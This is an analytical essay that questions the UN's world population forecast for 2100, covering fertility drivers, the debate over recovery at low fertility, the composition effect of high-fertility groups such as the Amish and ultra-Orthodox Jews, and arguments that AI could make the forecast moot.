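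Contraception helps couples have only the children they want, but fertility can fall without modern methods. Nineteenth-century Europeans had fewer children by using withdrawal and marrying late. In Western Europe, women married at 23 or later on average, and by the end of the century at least one in ten never married.

Women's work affects fertility because the more women earn, the more income a mother gives up by staying at home. Pensions and child survival affect it too. The Economist's *Humanity will shrink, far sooner than you think* (2025) points out that people with social security don't need children to support them in old age, and that parents don't need "spares" when nearly all children survive. Governments influence most of these conditions, since they run schools, pay pensions and decide whether abortion is legal.

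Reproductive technology affects the ages at which women can have children. The UN's demographers project births to women aged 10 to 54, so if a treatment made it common to give birth at 58, their calculation would leave out those births.

These conditions do not always have the same effect. City dwellers in Europe and the United States typically had fewer children than country people, but Keyfitz reports that in some poorer countries people who moved to the city kept having as many children as those who stayed behind. Fertility can even rise early in modernisation, because health improves and mothers switch to bottle-feeding, which does not delay the next pregnancy as breastfeeding does. Keyfitz cites studies that found such a rise in Zaire and among Indigenous people in Canada.

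### Why a forecast might hold only if society stays on course

These links between society and family size lead to an argument about any fertility forecast for 2100:

1. The number of children people have depends on schooling, contraception, women's work, marriage, the cost of children, government policy and reproductive technology.
2. The UN's model learns how fertility changes from the years 1950 to 2023.
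3. Over the next 75 years, these conditions may change in ways that have no precedent in that period.
4. The forecast is therefore reliable only if they don't.

Most demographers would agree that fertility depends on social conditions, and the dates are a fact about the model. The argument is weakest where it infers from new conditions that the forecast will be wrong. An unprecedented change matters only if it alters how many children people have, and several changes could offset one another. The error could also go in either direction, since cheaper childcare might raise fertility and better contraception might lower it. Someone who accepts the argument has reason to want a wider prediction interval, but not yet to prefer a central figure of 9 billion to one of 10.2 billion.

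A simple calculation shows two ways in which the forecast could fail. Suppose fertility depends only on how long women spend at school. Each extra year of schooling lowers the TFR by $b$ children, and average schooling rises by $v$ years per calendar year. The yearly fall in the TFR is then

$$b \times v$$

The UN's model uses past declines to estimate how fast fertility falls at each level of fertility. It does not separate how fast schooling spreads from how much each extra year of schooling lowers fertility. As an invented example, suppose each extra year of schooling lowers the total fertility rate (TFR) by 0.3 children per woman, and average schooling rises by 0.2 years annually. The TFR then falls by 0.06 a year, or 1.8 over thirty years. The fall would be only 0.9 if schooling spread half as fast, or if it spread at the same rate but each extra year had half the effect.

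The UN Population Division's warnings are mostly about the pace of change, $v$ in this example. A change in $b$ would be harder to notice because school enrolment would still be rising on schedule.

### Does the model freeze society?

People who say the forecast assumes a stable society may mean that the model holds society fixed as it is today or, more weakly, that it assumes society will keep changing much as it has since 1950.

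Where fertility is still falling, the UN's medium scenario implicitly assumes that society will change. It has African fertility falling from almost four children per woman to close to two by 2100. It's hard to see how that could happen without many more girls finishing school, later marriage and much wider use of contraception. The model doesn't include these changes explicitly, but it allows for their effects if they come at roughly the pace seen in the past. Only a separate UN scenario holds birth rates at their 2023 level.

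Where fertility is already low, the strong claim is closer to the truth. In phase III, a simulated path fluctuates randomly around a fixed long-run level. Housing costs, careers and tastes can change, but the model assumes that their combined effect on family size stays about the same. In the United States, the TFR has fallen almost continuously since 2010, from 1.9 to 1.6. According to The Economist, the UN expects the rate to stay at 1.6 for the rest of the century.

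Every simulated path eventually enters phase III, so the assumption of a fixed level applies to more of the world the further ahead the forecast goes.

### Will very low fertility recover?

The UN projects that fertility will rise where it is lowest. John Wilmoth of the UN Population Division told The Economist that one reason is "an expectation of continuing social progress towards gender equality and women's empowerment". Women might have more children if doing so did less damage to their careers and finances.

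The expected recovery in fertility therefore rests on a social assumption about gender equality, although the model has no term for it. The assumption is that women's progress, which has so far gone together with smaller families, will start to go together with larger ones. Wilmoth concedes that the case is not "air-tight". Anne Goujon of IIASA calls the expected rebound "a bit of wishful thinking" and says IIASA's next round will include scenarios in which fertility keeps falling.

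The best-known evidence that fertility can recover in highly developed countries comes from Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari (2009), in *Advances in development reverse fertility declines*. They compared fertility with the Human Development Index, a score from 0 to 1 that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. At low and medium scores, fertility fell as countries developed. Above about 0.86, further development went with higher fertility, giving the curve a reversed J shape. National Geographic's *Fertility rates climb back up in the most developed countries* reports that they did not expect fertility to rise above replacement level again. In 2011 they limited the claim to countries with relatively high gender equality.

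The original data ended in 2005, when fertility was rising across much of the rich world. Gaddy (2021), in *A decade of TFR declines*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2018. He used a newer version of the index, on which 0.8 corresponds roughly to the old threshold.

In the 27 countries that had reached 0.8 on the index by 2000, the total fertility rate (TFR) rose by an average of 0.11 between 2000 and 2010, then fell by 0.16 between 2010 and 2018. Apart from Israel, only Czechia and Germany had more than a negligible increase in the second period. Across 40 highly developed countries, a gain of 0.05 in the index was associated with a fall of about 0.03 in the TFR, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The result didn't change when the analysis included only countries with high gender equality.

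Later motherhood doesn't seem to explain the fall in fertility after 2010. In 23 countries with suitable data, Gaddy found a median decline of 0.125 children per woman even after correcting for changes in the timing of births.

The original pattern may also have come from combining different kinds of countries. Gaddy describes a 2014 study by Lesthaeghe and Permanyer, who compared regions within Europe. The north and west were more developed and had higher fertility than the south and east. But within each group, the more developed regions did not have higher fertility. Something else about northern and western Europe, such as its family policies or customs, could account for the difference.

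Myrskylä himself has since found that the relationship broke down. *Rethinking Fertility Trends in Developed Countries* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, describes a study of American states from 1969 to 2020 that he wrote with Henrik-Alexander Schubert and two other colleagues. The J-shape appeared in their data only before 2010. After that, fertility fell in every state, whatever its level of development.

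Schubert still argues that economic stability and gender equality can raise fertility. That may be right, but most of the evidence comes from before the relationship stopped holding. The American result also directly supports the argument about social conditions. A pattern that had held for decades ended within a few years, and the researchers can suggest only possible reasons, such as the recession of 2007–08 and changing values.

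### The low fertility trap

Some demographers doubt that fertility will stop falling, let alone recover. In 2006, Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues proposed a "low fertility trap", in which low fertility can reinforce itself. Fewer births now mean fewer mothers later. Children who grow up among small families may come to want small families themselves. Young adults in an ageing economy may expect to earn too little for the life they want, and put off having children. Having fewer mothers reduces births but doesn't lower the TFR, so the changes in wishes and expectations would have to be what keeps the TFR falling.

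Keyfitz describes a theory by John Grauman that starts from much the same childhood experience and reaches the opposite conclusion. In his account, people raised with one sibling think bringing up children is easy, so they have three or four. Those children see the drawbacks of a large family and have fewer of their own. Fertility would then rise and fall in waves two generations long.

The evidence fits a mild version of the trap. According to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025), fertility that has dropped to 1.5 children per woman or below has historically remained low. But it doesn't necessarily keep falling. Fertility rose by about 0.2 children per woman in both Germany and Czechia between 2010 and 2018, and it has risen in South Korea since its low in 2023.

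The UN Population Division cites research on the low-fertility trap to support its projection that fertility will stay low in the near future in countries where it has long been low and shows no sign of rising. This projection doesn't settle what happens later in the century, which matters more for the population in 2100.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a downward long-term fertility trend in 219 countries and territories and no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them, according to the Chinese news report *Global Fertility May Fall Below Replacement for the First Time in 2026* (Red Star News, 2026). They suggest that very rich countries may eventually have the highest fertility in the world, though still below replacement. But a long-term trend responds slowly to new data, so their method could easily miss a recovery that had just begun.

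### Ten more years of decline

Even if fertility does stabilise, the timing makes a large difference. The Economist's journalists calculated that in 182 of 210 countries, the UN expects fertility to follow a more upward path over the next 75 years than it has since 2013. Where fertility has been falling, the UN expects the decline to slow, stop or reverse. The journalists assumed the same change would happen later, with recent trends continuing until then.

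If recent trends continue for one extra year, world population peaks three years earlier and 130 million lower. If they continue for ten extra years, the peak moves from 2084 to 2065. An accompanying editorial, The Economist's *Peak human* (2025), puts that peak at 9.6 billion, with the population falling to 8.9 billion by 2100.

If recent trends continued for ten more years, the population in 2100 would be just below 9.0 billion, the bottom of the UN's 95 per cent interval. In the UN's model, a population that small has less than a one in forty chance. The required change in fertility is not extreme. In the UN's scenarios, half a child fewer per woman reduces the 2100 population by about 3.2 billion, so a shortfall of 1.3 billion corresponds to roughly 0.2 fewer children per woman.

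The calculation tests sensitivity and is not a forecast. For some countries, the recent trend predicts future fertility poorly. South Korea's TFR fell from about 1.2 to 0.72 in a decade. Another fall of the same size would take it to about 0.2, and another fall of the same percentage would take it to about 0.4, but it rose to 0.80 in 2025.

The case for further decline is stronger in countries where fertility still varies widely between regions. Women in Delhi have about 1.2 children each. Women in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two poorer states with about 300 million people in total, have more than twice as many, but their fertility is falling. India's national rate of 1.9 can therefore keep falling even if Delhi's has stopped falling.

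The Economist also lists countries where fertility has recently been far below the UN's expectations. Turkey's TFR was 1.48 in 2024, a level the UN had not expected before 2100. The UN expected a rate of 1.63 for Colombia and gave only a 2.5 per cent chance of a rate below 1.4, but the national statistics agency put it at 1.2 in 2023.

Such examples need careful interpretation because the journalists were looking for surprises. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, about six of the 237 countries and areas should fall below their 2.5 per cent limits. A count of all the countries below their limits would be stronger evidence than a few striking cases.

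### When governments change the rules

Government policy can change fertility much faster than schooling or incomes usually do. Romania and China are the clearest examples. The table gives approximate TFRs before and after major policy changes.

| Policy | TFR before | TFR after |
|---|---|---|
| Romania bans most abortions, October 1966 | 1.9 in 1966 | 3.7 in 1967, 2.9 in 1970 |
| Romania lifts the ban, December 1989 | 2.2 in 1989 | 1.8 in 1990, 1.5 in 1992 |
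| China campaigns for later marriage and fewer births, 1970s | 5.8 in 1970 | 2.7 in 1979 |
| China introduces the one-child policy, 1979–80 | 2.7 in 1979 | about 2.5 in 1990 |
| China allows all couples two children, 2016 | 1.7 in 2015 | 1.8 in 2017, about 1.0 in 2023 |

In Romania, abortion had been the main form of birth control, and modern contraceptives were scarce. When the government banned most abortions, births nearly doubled within a year. No model based on past fertility could have predicted this. At a total fertility rate of 1.9, the type of curve the UN uses gives an expected change of only a few hundredths of a child a year, but Romania's rate rose by 1.8.

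The jump in fertility did not last. Women found other ways to avoid births, including illegal abortions that killed thousands of them, and by the early 1980s fertility was again close to two children per woman. A forecast that ignored the ban would have been badly wrong about fertility in 1967 but not far wrong about fertility in 1983. It would still have underestimated the total population, because the extra children had been born and many later became parents.

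Most of the decline in China's fertility came before the one-child policy. During the 1970s, officials pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Child mortality was also falling and schooling was spreading, so the campaign was not the only cause. But China's steepest decline, about two children per woman in five years, was twice as fast as Thailand's, which suggests that official pressure at least sped up the decline.

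After the limits were lifted, births rose briefly, then fell sharply. By 2016, housing and schooling were expensive, many women had careers, and small families were normal, so families stayed small even without the limits.

Governments that try to raise fertility with money have had less success than Romania had with coercion. *Peak human* reports that Hungary spends 6 per cent of GDP on policies to encourage births, but its fertility is still below replacement. Some studies suggest that its payments have mostly changed when people have children rather than how many they have.

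The UN's model treats the Romanian and Chinese figures as part of the ordinary historical record. Both countries are among the 39 places in phase III, so their records also help determine the long-run fertility level of other countries. Forecasts therefore include some of the effects of past coercion, but forecasters cannot use the model to predict when a government might try coercion again.

### Can knowing the causes improve a forecast?

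Keyfitz doubted that forecasting social conditions and calculating fertility from the results would help. In 1981 he had compared 1,000 population forecasts with what happened and found "ample room for improvement". In a passage from that study that Lutz and Goldstein quote, he argued that demographers can be held responsible for telling the public how large their errors are likely to be, but not for failing to foresee the population twenty years ahead.

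The following year, he searched theories of fertility for knowledge that forecasters had neglected. He found many convincing explanations of the past but very little that would improve a forecast, and gave six reasons why.

Many findings about fertility hold only if everything else stays the same. A study may show that more education lowers fertility under that condition, but a forecaster knows that other things will change too.

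A stronger effect can also hide a real one. The economist Richard Easterlin had argued that people born into small generations face less competition for jobs, feel better off and have more children. Keyfitz thought this was the best explanation of the American baby boom. But he saw that women's growing interest in careers could hide the effect in future, and he expected the 1980s to show which was stronger. American fertility rose during that decade, but only from about 1.8 to 2.1 children per woman, far short of another baby boom.

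A theory may correctly predict that births will fall after deaths do, but not whether the delay will be five years or thirty. Keyfitz calculated that in a poor country, the longer delay could lead to a population more than twice as large.

Some supposed causes of changes in fertility are harder to forecast than fertility itself. For example, people have more children in good economic times, but nobody can predict booms and recessions fifty years ahead. Even a well-measured relationship can change, as it did in the American states after 2010.

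Surveys of how many children women plan to have are useful for forecasting a decade ahead at most, because most births occur within about ten years of marriage. Keyfitz adds that forecasts based on these surveys had missed turning points even over shorter periods, because couples change their plans when circumstances change.

Nathan Keyfitz concluded that until someone finds a reliable way to forecast behaviour, demographers "cannot afford to be ashamed of extrapolating" from past patterns. His paper *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984) describes forecasting as "on the one hand impossible, on the other hand indispensable".

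Other demographers are more hopeful. Sanderson (1998) answered Keyfitz in the title of his review of projection models with social and economic variables, *Knowledge can improve forecasts*. IHME's researchers later tested their model on past years and reported smaller errors than the UN's model. Schooling is also easier to forecast than most causes of fertility. Most women who will be 30 in 2045 are already at school, so demographers can estimate their education fairly well. That advantage will be largely gone by 2100, when the women having children will be the daughters and granddaughters of today's schoolgirls.

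Ronald Lee (2025), in *Forecasting Population in an Uncertain World*, argues that forecasters need new methods because of recent surprises in the economy, the natural environment and birth and death rates. These methods include statistical models that use information from outside the population record. Such models would address part of Keyfitz's complaint, but they would not help with a cause that nobody has yet thought to measure or a familiar cause whose effect changes.

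### The case for extrapolating anyway

Defenders of the UN's approach can reply that society changed greatly between 1950 and 2023. The contraceptive pill arrived, mass schooling spread, women moved into paid work, the colonial empires ended and European communism collapsed. City populations in developing countries grew by an average of 4.4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970. Yet fertility fell in a broadly similar way under very different governments and religions. Keyfitz himself noted that quite different causes can be equivalent for a forecaster if they produce the same pattern.

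Past fertility declines are good grounds for forecasting further declines in countries where fertility is still high. Dozens of countries have gone from more than five children per woman to about two, and none has gone back to five. A forecaster can expect something similar in Ethiopia without knowing exactly why fertility fell in Thailand, Brazil and Iran.

The historical record is weaker evidence for countries where fertility is already low. It covers only a few decades of low fertility, in places that often went through the same recessions and changes in family life. The 39 places in phase III, the UN model's low-fertility phase, therefore provide less evidence than 39 independent cases would. Most of the major social changes since 1950 also lowered fertility, so the record contains little evidence about conditions that would raise it for long. The baby boom is the main exception, but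 the UN's data begin after it had started.

Defenders can also point out that no rival method predicts breaks in past trends. IHME extends past trends in schooling and contraception, IIASA relies on experts who have the same historical record as everyone else, and neural networks are trained on the same birth rates that the UN's model uses. The National Research Council warns that we should expect errors in any long-term forecast of human behaviour. Keyfitz thought people were no more likely to find a method that could account for future wars, plagues and prosperity than a way to change the earth's orbit.

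That justifies using extrapolation for the central figure, but it doesn't show that the prediction interval is wide enough. If nobody can foresee a lasting change that affects most of the world at once, forecasters have more reason to widen the interval, or at least to state prominently that it assumes no such change.

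## Could groups with large families reverse the decline?

A country's average fertility can rise without anyone changing their behaviour. If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, because of their upbringing, religion or genes, they make up a larger share of each new generation, and the average moves towards theirs. This argument counts against any projection that keeps fertility below replacement level indefinitely, as most projections to 2300 do. Unlike the UN's reason for expecting fertility to recover, it doesn't depend on life getting easier for mothers.

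### A minority of 1 per cent

Take a country where 1 per cent of people belong to a minority with a TFR of 6.3, and everyone else has a TFR of 1.5. Suppose that 85 per cent of the minority's children stay in the group as adults and have families of the same size. This share is the group's retention. With a replacement level of 2.1, the minority multiplies in each generation by

$$0.85 \times \frac{6.3}{2.1} = 2.55$$

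and the majority by 1.5/2.1, or 0.714. The table starts with a generation of 100 people and ignores those who leave the minority.

| Generation | Minority | Majority | Total | Average TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 70.7 | 73.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 36.1 | 52.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 42.3 | 25.8 | 68.1 | 4.5 |

The two groups are the same size after $n$ generations, where

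$$n = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(2.55/0.714)} \approx 3.6$$

That is a little over a century if generations are thirty years long. By then the total population is about 59 per cent of its starting size. If the people who leave join the majority and have as many children as the majority does, the groups become equal in size slightly later, after about 3.8 generations.

For the minority to grow without converts, it must satisfy

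$$\text{retention} \times \frac{\text{TFR}}{2.1} > 1$$

A minority with a total fertility rate (TFR) of 6.3 has three times as many children as replacement requires, so it must keep more than a third of them in the group to grow. If it keeps only 30 per cent, it shrinks by a tenth in each generation. A group with a TFR of 2.5 has to keep at least 84 per cent of its children to maintain its size.

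### What children inherit

People from larger families tend to have more children. *Cross-national patterns of intergenerational continuities in childbearing in developed countries* (2013) reports positive correlations between parents' and children's fertility in 46 populations from 28 developed countries. But the strength of this link can change. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

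Some of the link may be genetic. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews twin and family studies, most of which attribute 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in fertility within modern populations to genes. This share, called heritability, was close to zero among Danes before the demographic transition and rose as high as 40 or 50 per cent during it, possibly because a strong wish for children affects family size much more where couples can choose than where almost everyone has a large family.

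Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, use this kind of evidence to question the common belief that the demographic transition is irreversible. They suggest that fertility could rise because of natural selection, the difficulty of keeping a large and diverse population to the same small-family norm, or the growing quantity of resources that modernisation demands.

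*Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) argues that the balance between new mutations and natural selection has already changed enough to reduce people's physical ability to have children. If so, a stronger wish for children might not lead to more births.

### Fertility that rises by itself

Collins and Page put numbers on the genetic argument by changing one part of the UN's model. They kept its treatment of falling fertility, but in countries that had completed the decline they replaced the fixed long-run fertility level with an equation from animal breeding:

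$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \frac{h^2}{g}\,(\theta_t - f_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $f$ is the TFR, $h^2$ is heritability, set at 0.3, and $g$ is the number of five-year steps in a generation, set at six. $\theta$ is the average number of children in the family a child grows up in. It is larger than the average number of children per woman because larger families contribute more children to the average. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two children per woman, but the four children come from families of one, three, three and three, an average of 2.5.

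Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events. In that distribution, $\theta$ always equals $f+1$, so fertility is expected to rise by 0.3/6, or 0.05 children per woman, every five years, whatever its current level. The 17 such steps between 2010–15 and 2095–2100 would raise a country's fertility from 1.6 to 2.45.

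The table compares their median results for 2095–2100 with those of the UN's type of model, using the UN's 2017 data.

| Region | TFR, UN-type model | TFR with heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

In their projection, the world has 12.4 billion people in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and there is a less than 5 per cent chance that its population will have stabilised by then. Africa's population hardly differs between the two models because most African countries are still completing their fertility decline.

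Nothing in the equation stops the rise, but fertility in rich countries has so far fallen. The model implies an increase of about 0.08 children per woman between 2010 and 2018, whereas the TFR fell by an average of 0.16 in the 27 highly developed countries that Gaddy studied. Selection may still have slowed the decline, but if it added 0.08, other changes must have lowered fertility by about 0.24, or three times as much.

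Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new shocks or ways of life will lower fertility. They think such changes are plausible, since the past two centuries brought many, but argue that people who still have large families have already resisted the influence of careers, contraception and higher incomes, so only a new kind of influence would reduce their fertility.

### When new ways of life keep arriving

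Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built a model in which that assumption can fail. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that people in the model inherit a preference for a way of life that leads to many children or few, but can adopt only a way of life they have seen in others. At the start, 80 per cent of people would prefer the low-fertility way of life. Once it appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. The people who prefer large families then have more children, who mostly share their preference, and after some generations fertility recovers.

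In another version, several preferences affect fertility, children can differ more from their parents, and new ways of life keep appearing. Someone whose parents rejected one reason for having a small family may accept a newer one, so low fertility can last as long as new ways of life keep appearing. Inheritance pushes fertility up in both versions, but they differ on whether that is enough to end low fertility.

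The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, contrasts Collins and Page's result with a 2022 reply in the journal *Demography*, which argues that inheritance between generations is not enough for long-run growth. One reason is the retention condition. The reply gives an example in which women with large families have 1.2 daughters each, equivalent to a TFR of about 2.5, and women with small families have 0.33, or a TFR of about 0.7. Of the daughters from large families, 80 per cent have large families themselves. So do 25 per cent of the daughters from small families. If $H$ and $L$ are the numbers of women with large and small families, then

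$$H' = 0.8 \times 1.2\,H + 0.25 \times 0.33\,L$$

$$L' = 0.2 \times 1.2\,H + 0.75 \times 0.33\,L$$

In the long run, the whole population shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation. Yet a survey of these women would find a clear correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility. The correlation alone therefore can't show that a population will grow.

The reply's other reason is that a group's fertility can be high relative to other groups and still fall below replacement. In 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries surveyed, women born later had fewer children by the age of 30. In India, fertility fell in all sixteen groups defined by region, religion, schooling, and urban or rural residence. If the group with the largest families eventually averages 1.8 children per woman, the population will still shrink even if that group comes to make up all of it.

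This refutes the claim that growth must return, but growth could still return. A group that kept both its fertility and its retention of members high enough would eventually make up most of the population, and at least two groups have kept both that high for decades.

### The Amish

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who speak a German dialect, travel by horse and buggy and restrict their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200. There were about 5,000 in 1900, according to Amish America's *7 Million Amish by 2100?*. Their population has therefore doubled about every twenty years since then, while fertility fell nearly everywhere else.

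Researchers have unusually good data on Amish fertility. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, in *Amish fertility in the United States*, compared Amish population records with a national survey. They identified probable Amish households in the survey by language, farming and the lack of a telephone. Both sources gave a TFR of just over six. Anderson told Penn State that about 85 per cent of people born Amish remain Amish and that he had found only 154 outsiders who joined in the past 70 or 80 years. With a TFR of 6.1, these figures imply that each generation is almost 2.5 times as large as the last. The Amish are therefore close to the hypothetical minority in the two-group model.

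Amish retention may even have improved. A comment under *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an essay on an internet forum, quotes an estimate by Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran that the share of young people who leave has fallen from 18–24 per cent to 10–15 per cent. They suggest that the Amish are becoming genetically better suited to Amish life, because those who like it least leave in every generation. Others in the discussion say the outside world may instead have become less attractive.

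Amish fertility has varied over time, though. In Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018), Lyman Stone reports that in one Ohio settlement, women born in the first half of the twentieth century had more than seven children each, and later generations had fewer, a decline about as large as in the United States as a whole. Most Amish reject most forms of birth control, but many accept some spacing of births, and their businesses depend on outside customers. Stone concludes that economic conditions affect the size of their families too.

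Growth also seems to have slowed recently. Elizabethtown College's figures show that the population grew by 32 per cent in the nine years to 2026, a rate that would double it in about 22 years. In the latest year it grew by 2.5 per cent, which would double it in 28 years. A single year's estimate is weak evidence, but a small change in the growth rate greatly alters a long extrapolation.

### Ultra-Orthodox Jews

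Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, are a much larger group. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society* (2025), they are growing faster in Israel than any other population in the developed countries. The institute counted about 1.45 million of them, or 14.3 per cent of Israel's population, according to Israel National News. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs counted 1.26 million in late 2024, according to Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*. The gap is too large to be a year's growth, so the two institutes probably define the group differently.

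Israel's statistics bureau puts Haredi fertility at 6.5 children per woman in 2022, down from 7.2 in 2000. Ynet's *Israel’s high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn* reports that another institute calculated 6.2 from birth records. The decline was modest even though the government cut child allowances in the early 2000s and the share of Haredi women with jobs rose from 47 to 81 per cent. Paid work for women usually goes together with small families, but it has had little visible effect here. All Israel News links the decline to housing, living costs and a growing number of women with academic education.

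Haredi retention is harder to estimate, because people who leave have an obvious alternative in more moderate forms of Judaism. But at 6.2 children per woman, the group would still almost double each generation if a third of its children left.

Israel already shows the composition effect nationally. If the 13 per cent of women who are ultra-Orthodox have an average of 6.2 children and the national average is 2.9, other women have about 2.4, so the minority raises the average by half a child. The effect should increase, because the Israel Democracy Institute projects that almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox by 2050 (Tercatin, *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*).

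The Haredim and the Amish will have a tiny effect on world population in 2100. The forum essay puts the number of Haredim worldwide at nearly 2 million, and adding the Amish brings the total to about 2.4 million. If both groups doubled every twenty years until 2100, they would number about 31 million, or 0.3 per cent of the UN's projected world population.

Because the Amish and Haredim start as such a small share of the population, the total would also fall further before any recovery. At the growth rates in the two-group model, they would equal everyone else in number after about 6.4 generations, or 190 years. By then the total population would be less than a quarter of its starting size.

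### The groups that stopped growing

Of the religious groups expected to grow through large families, the Amish and the Haredim are the ones that have done so. In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that strict religious groups would grow as a share of the population because they had more children and kept most of them in the faith. Besides the Amish and the Haredim, he expected growth among American evangelicals, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons.

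The retrospective essay finds that most of those expectations have failed so far. Kaufmann had cited a projection that the number of Mormons would grow by 30 per cent per decade, which its author considered conservative. The number grew by less than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 to 16.7 million, and the number of children newly added to the church's records fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019. Fertility dropped below replacement level in Utah, where about two thirds of people are Mormon, and among Hispanic people in the United States. Fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers there now identify as Catholic.

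Religious families in France have had more children than secular ones since the eighteenth century, yet France has become one of the more secular countries in Europe because people left religion faster than higher fertility could replace them. Tests of the composition argument that use only the Amish and the Haredim are biased, because they select groups already known to have grown.

### Half of America by 2250

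In an appendix to Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander extends current trends to 2250 and gets an American population of 450 million Amish, 100 million Orthodox Jews and 430 million others. He offers this half-jokingly, because his main argument is that new technology will make such extrapolations pointless. But he defends the growth rate, arguing that "the Amish never change".

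Alexander's result is extremely sensitive to the growth rate. Starting from 421,200 people in 2026, doubling every twenty years gives almost 1 billion Amish in 2250. The average growth rate since 2017 gives about 445 million, very close to his number, and the latest year's rate gives about 100 million. If Amish fertility fell to four children per woman, with retention still at 85 per cent and generations of 26 years, there would be about 27 million.

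Alexander also assumes the rest of the population stays at 430 million from 2100 to 2250, which requires either replacement-level fertility or steady immigration. With 1.5 children per woman and no immigration, that population would shrink to about 80 million in five generations. The Amish could then become a majority with far fewer people than he expects, because the country would be much smaller.

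### Decline, then growth from the edges

In Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson forecasts that world population will fall and that, starting in about forty years, the economy will shrink and innovation will pause for several centuries. He expects population to then grow again from insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. Groups that reject new technology normally fall behind the rest of the world, but he argues that they would lose little by rejecting it during a long pause in innovation. He compares them to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire.

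He allows for some ways out, including much longer lives, human-level AI, and successful government efforts to raise fertility. He also concedes that lasting groups of this kind are "a pretty rare thing".

Hanson is sceptical that selection will soon end the decline without such groups. He asks why, if selection were strong enough, it did not show up during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or in the past few centuries of falling fertility. The ancient cases are weak evidence if family size becomes strongly heritable only when most couples can control it. The modern cases are stronger evidence, because France has had small families for about two centuries and its fertility is still below replacement. In a comment, one of the two researchers who developed the heritability model calls the question fair but replies that anyone who expects culture to keep fertility low must explain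 how it can keep outweighing an effect that accumulates with every generation.

### The same assumption in another place

The composition argument is meant to correct forecasters who assume that low fertility will last, but it also assumes that some groups will keep their customs for centuries while the society around them changes. Amish history gives reason to doubt this. In the second half of the nineteenth century, so many people left for more modern forms of church life that the traditional Amish population fell by two thirds. Today farmland is becoming too expensive for many Amish families, and more of them work in manufacturing.

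A group's growth can undermine the conditions that made it possible. Amish workshops sell to non-Amish customers, who would be relatively scarce in a country that was half Amish. In Israel, arguments over military service and men's employment have become more urgent as the Haredi share of the population has risen, and a government could change the rules that help the community live apart.

Defenders can answer that the argument doesn't depend on any particular group. If the Amish modernise, another group may take their place, and the nineteenth-century losses only delayed Amish growth by a generation or two. Amish fertility could also fall by more than half before the group began to shrink, because with 85 per cent retention any TFR above about 2.5 is enough for growth.

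That makes an eventual recovery more plausible, but its date remains almost entirely uncertain. If the Amish had a TFR of 3 and retained 85 per cent of their children, each generation would be only 21 per cent larger than the last. They would need about 36 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to reach the 450 million that Alexander projects for 2250.

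## Could new technology make a forecast for 2100 meaningless?

Scott Alexander's projection of 450 million Amish was half a joke because he doesn't expect present trends to last even until 2100. He wrote in the same 2022 essay for Astral Codex Ten that "2100 is not a real year". He thinks AI will probably transform the world before then, and that if it doesn't, genetic engineering for higher intelligence will. He puts the chance that neither happens at 5 to 10 per cent.

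Alexander goes further than the general argument that a forecast may fail if social conditions change in new ways. He is nearly certain that they will, and he thinks the change will be too large for population trends to be worth discussing.

### What the argument needs

His reasoning has three steps:

1. Unless humanity dies of something else first, AI or genetic engineering will very probably bring about a "technological singularity" before 2100.
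2. After that, today's trends in births and deaths will no longer show how many people there will be, or the number will no longer matter.
3. There is therefore no point in worrying about the population in 2100.

Alexander defines a singularity as a change so profound that speculating about what follows is pointless. By that definition, a singularity before 2100 would make a forecast for that year meaningless, but the definition also makes it much harder to prove that a singularity is coming. The argument must show both that very capable AI is coming and that it will change how many children people have, how long they live, or whether the size of a population matters. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which forecasts of AI progress don't address.

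The 5 to 10 per cent is less extreme than it looks. If AI and genetic engineering each had a 70 to 75 per cent chance of transforming the world by 2100, and the two were independent, the chance that neither would do so would be 6 to 9 per cent. They aren't fully independent, since a long war or a collapse in research could stop both. Genetic engineering would also be a slow substitute for AI, because children born with altered genes in 2070 would be only 30 in 2100.

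Alexander also thinks that science gets harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries, and that without more researchers, progress might become ten times slower each century. If so, a transformation has to come soon or AI has to do much of the research. The idea of AI doing that much research was speculative in 2022. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

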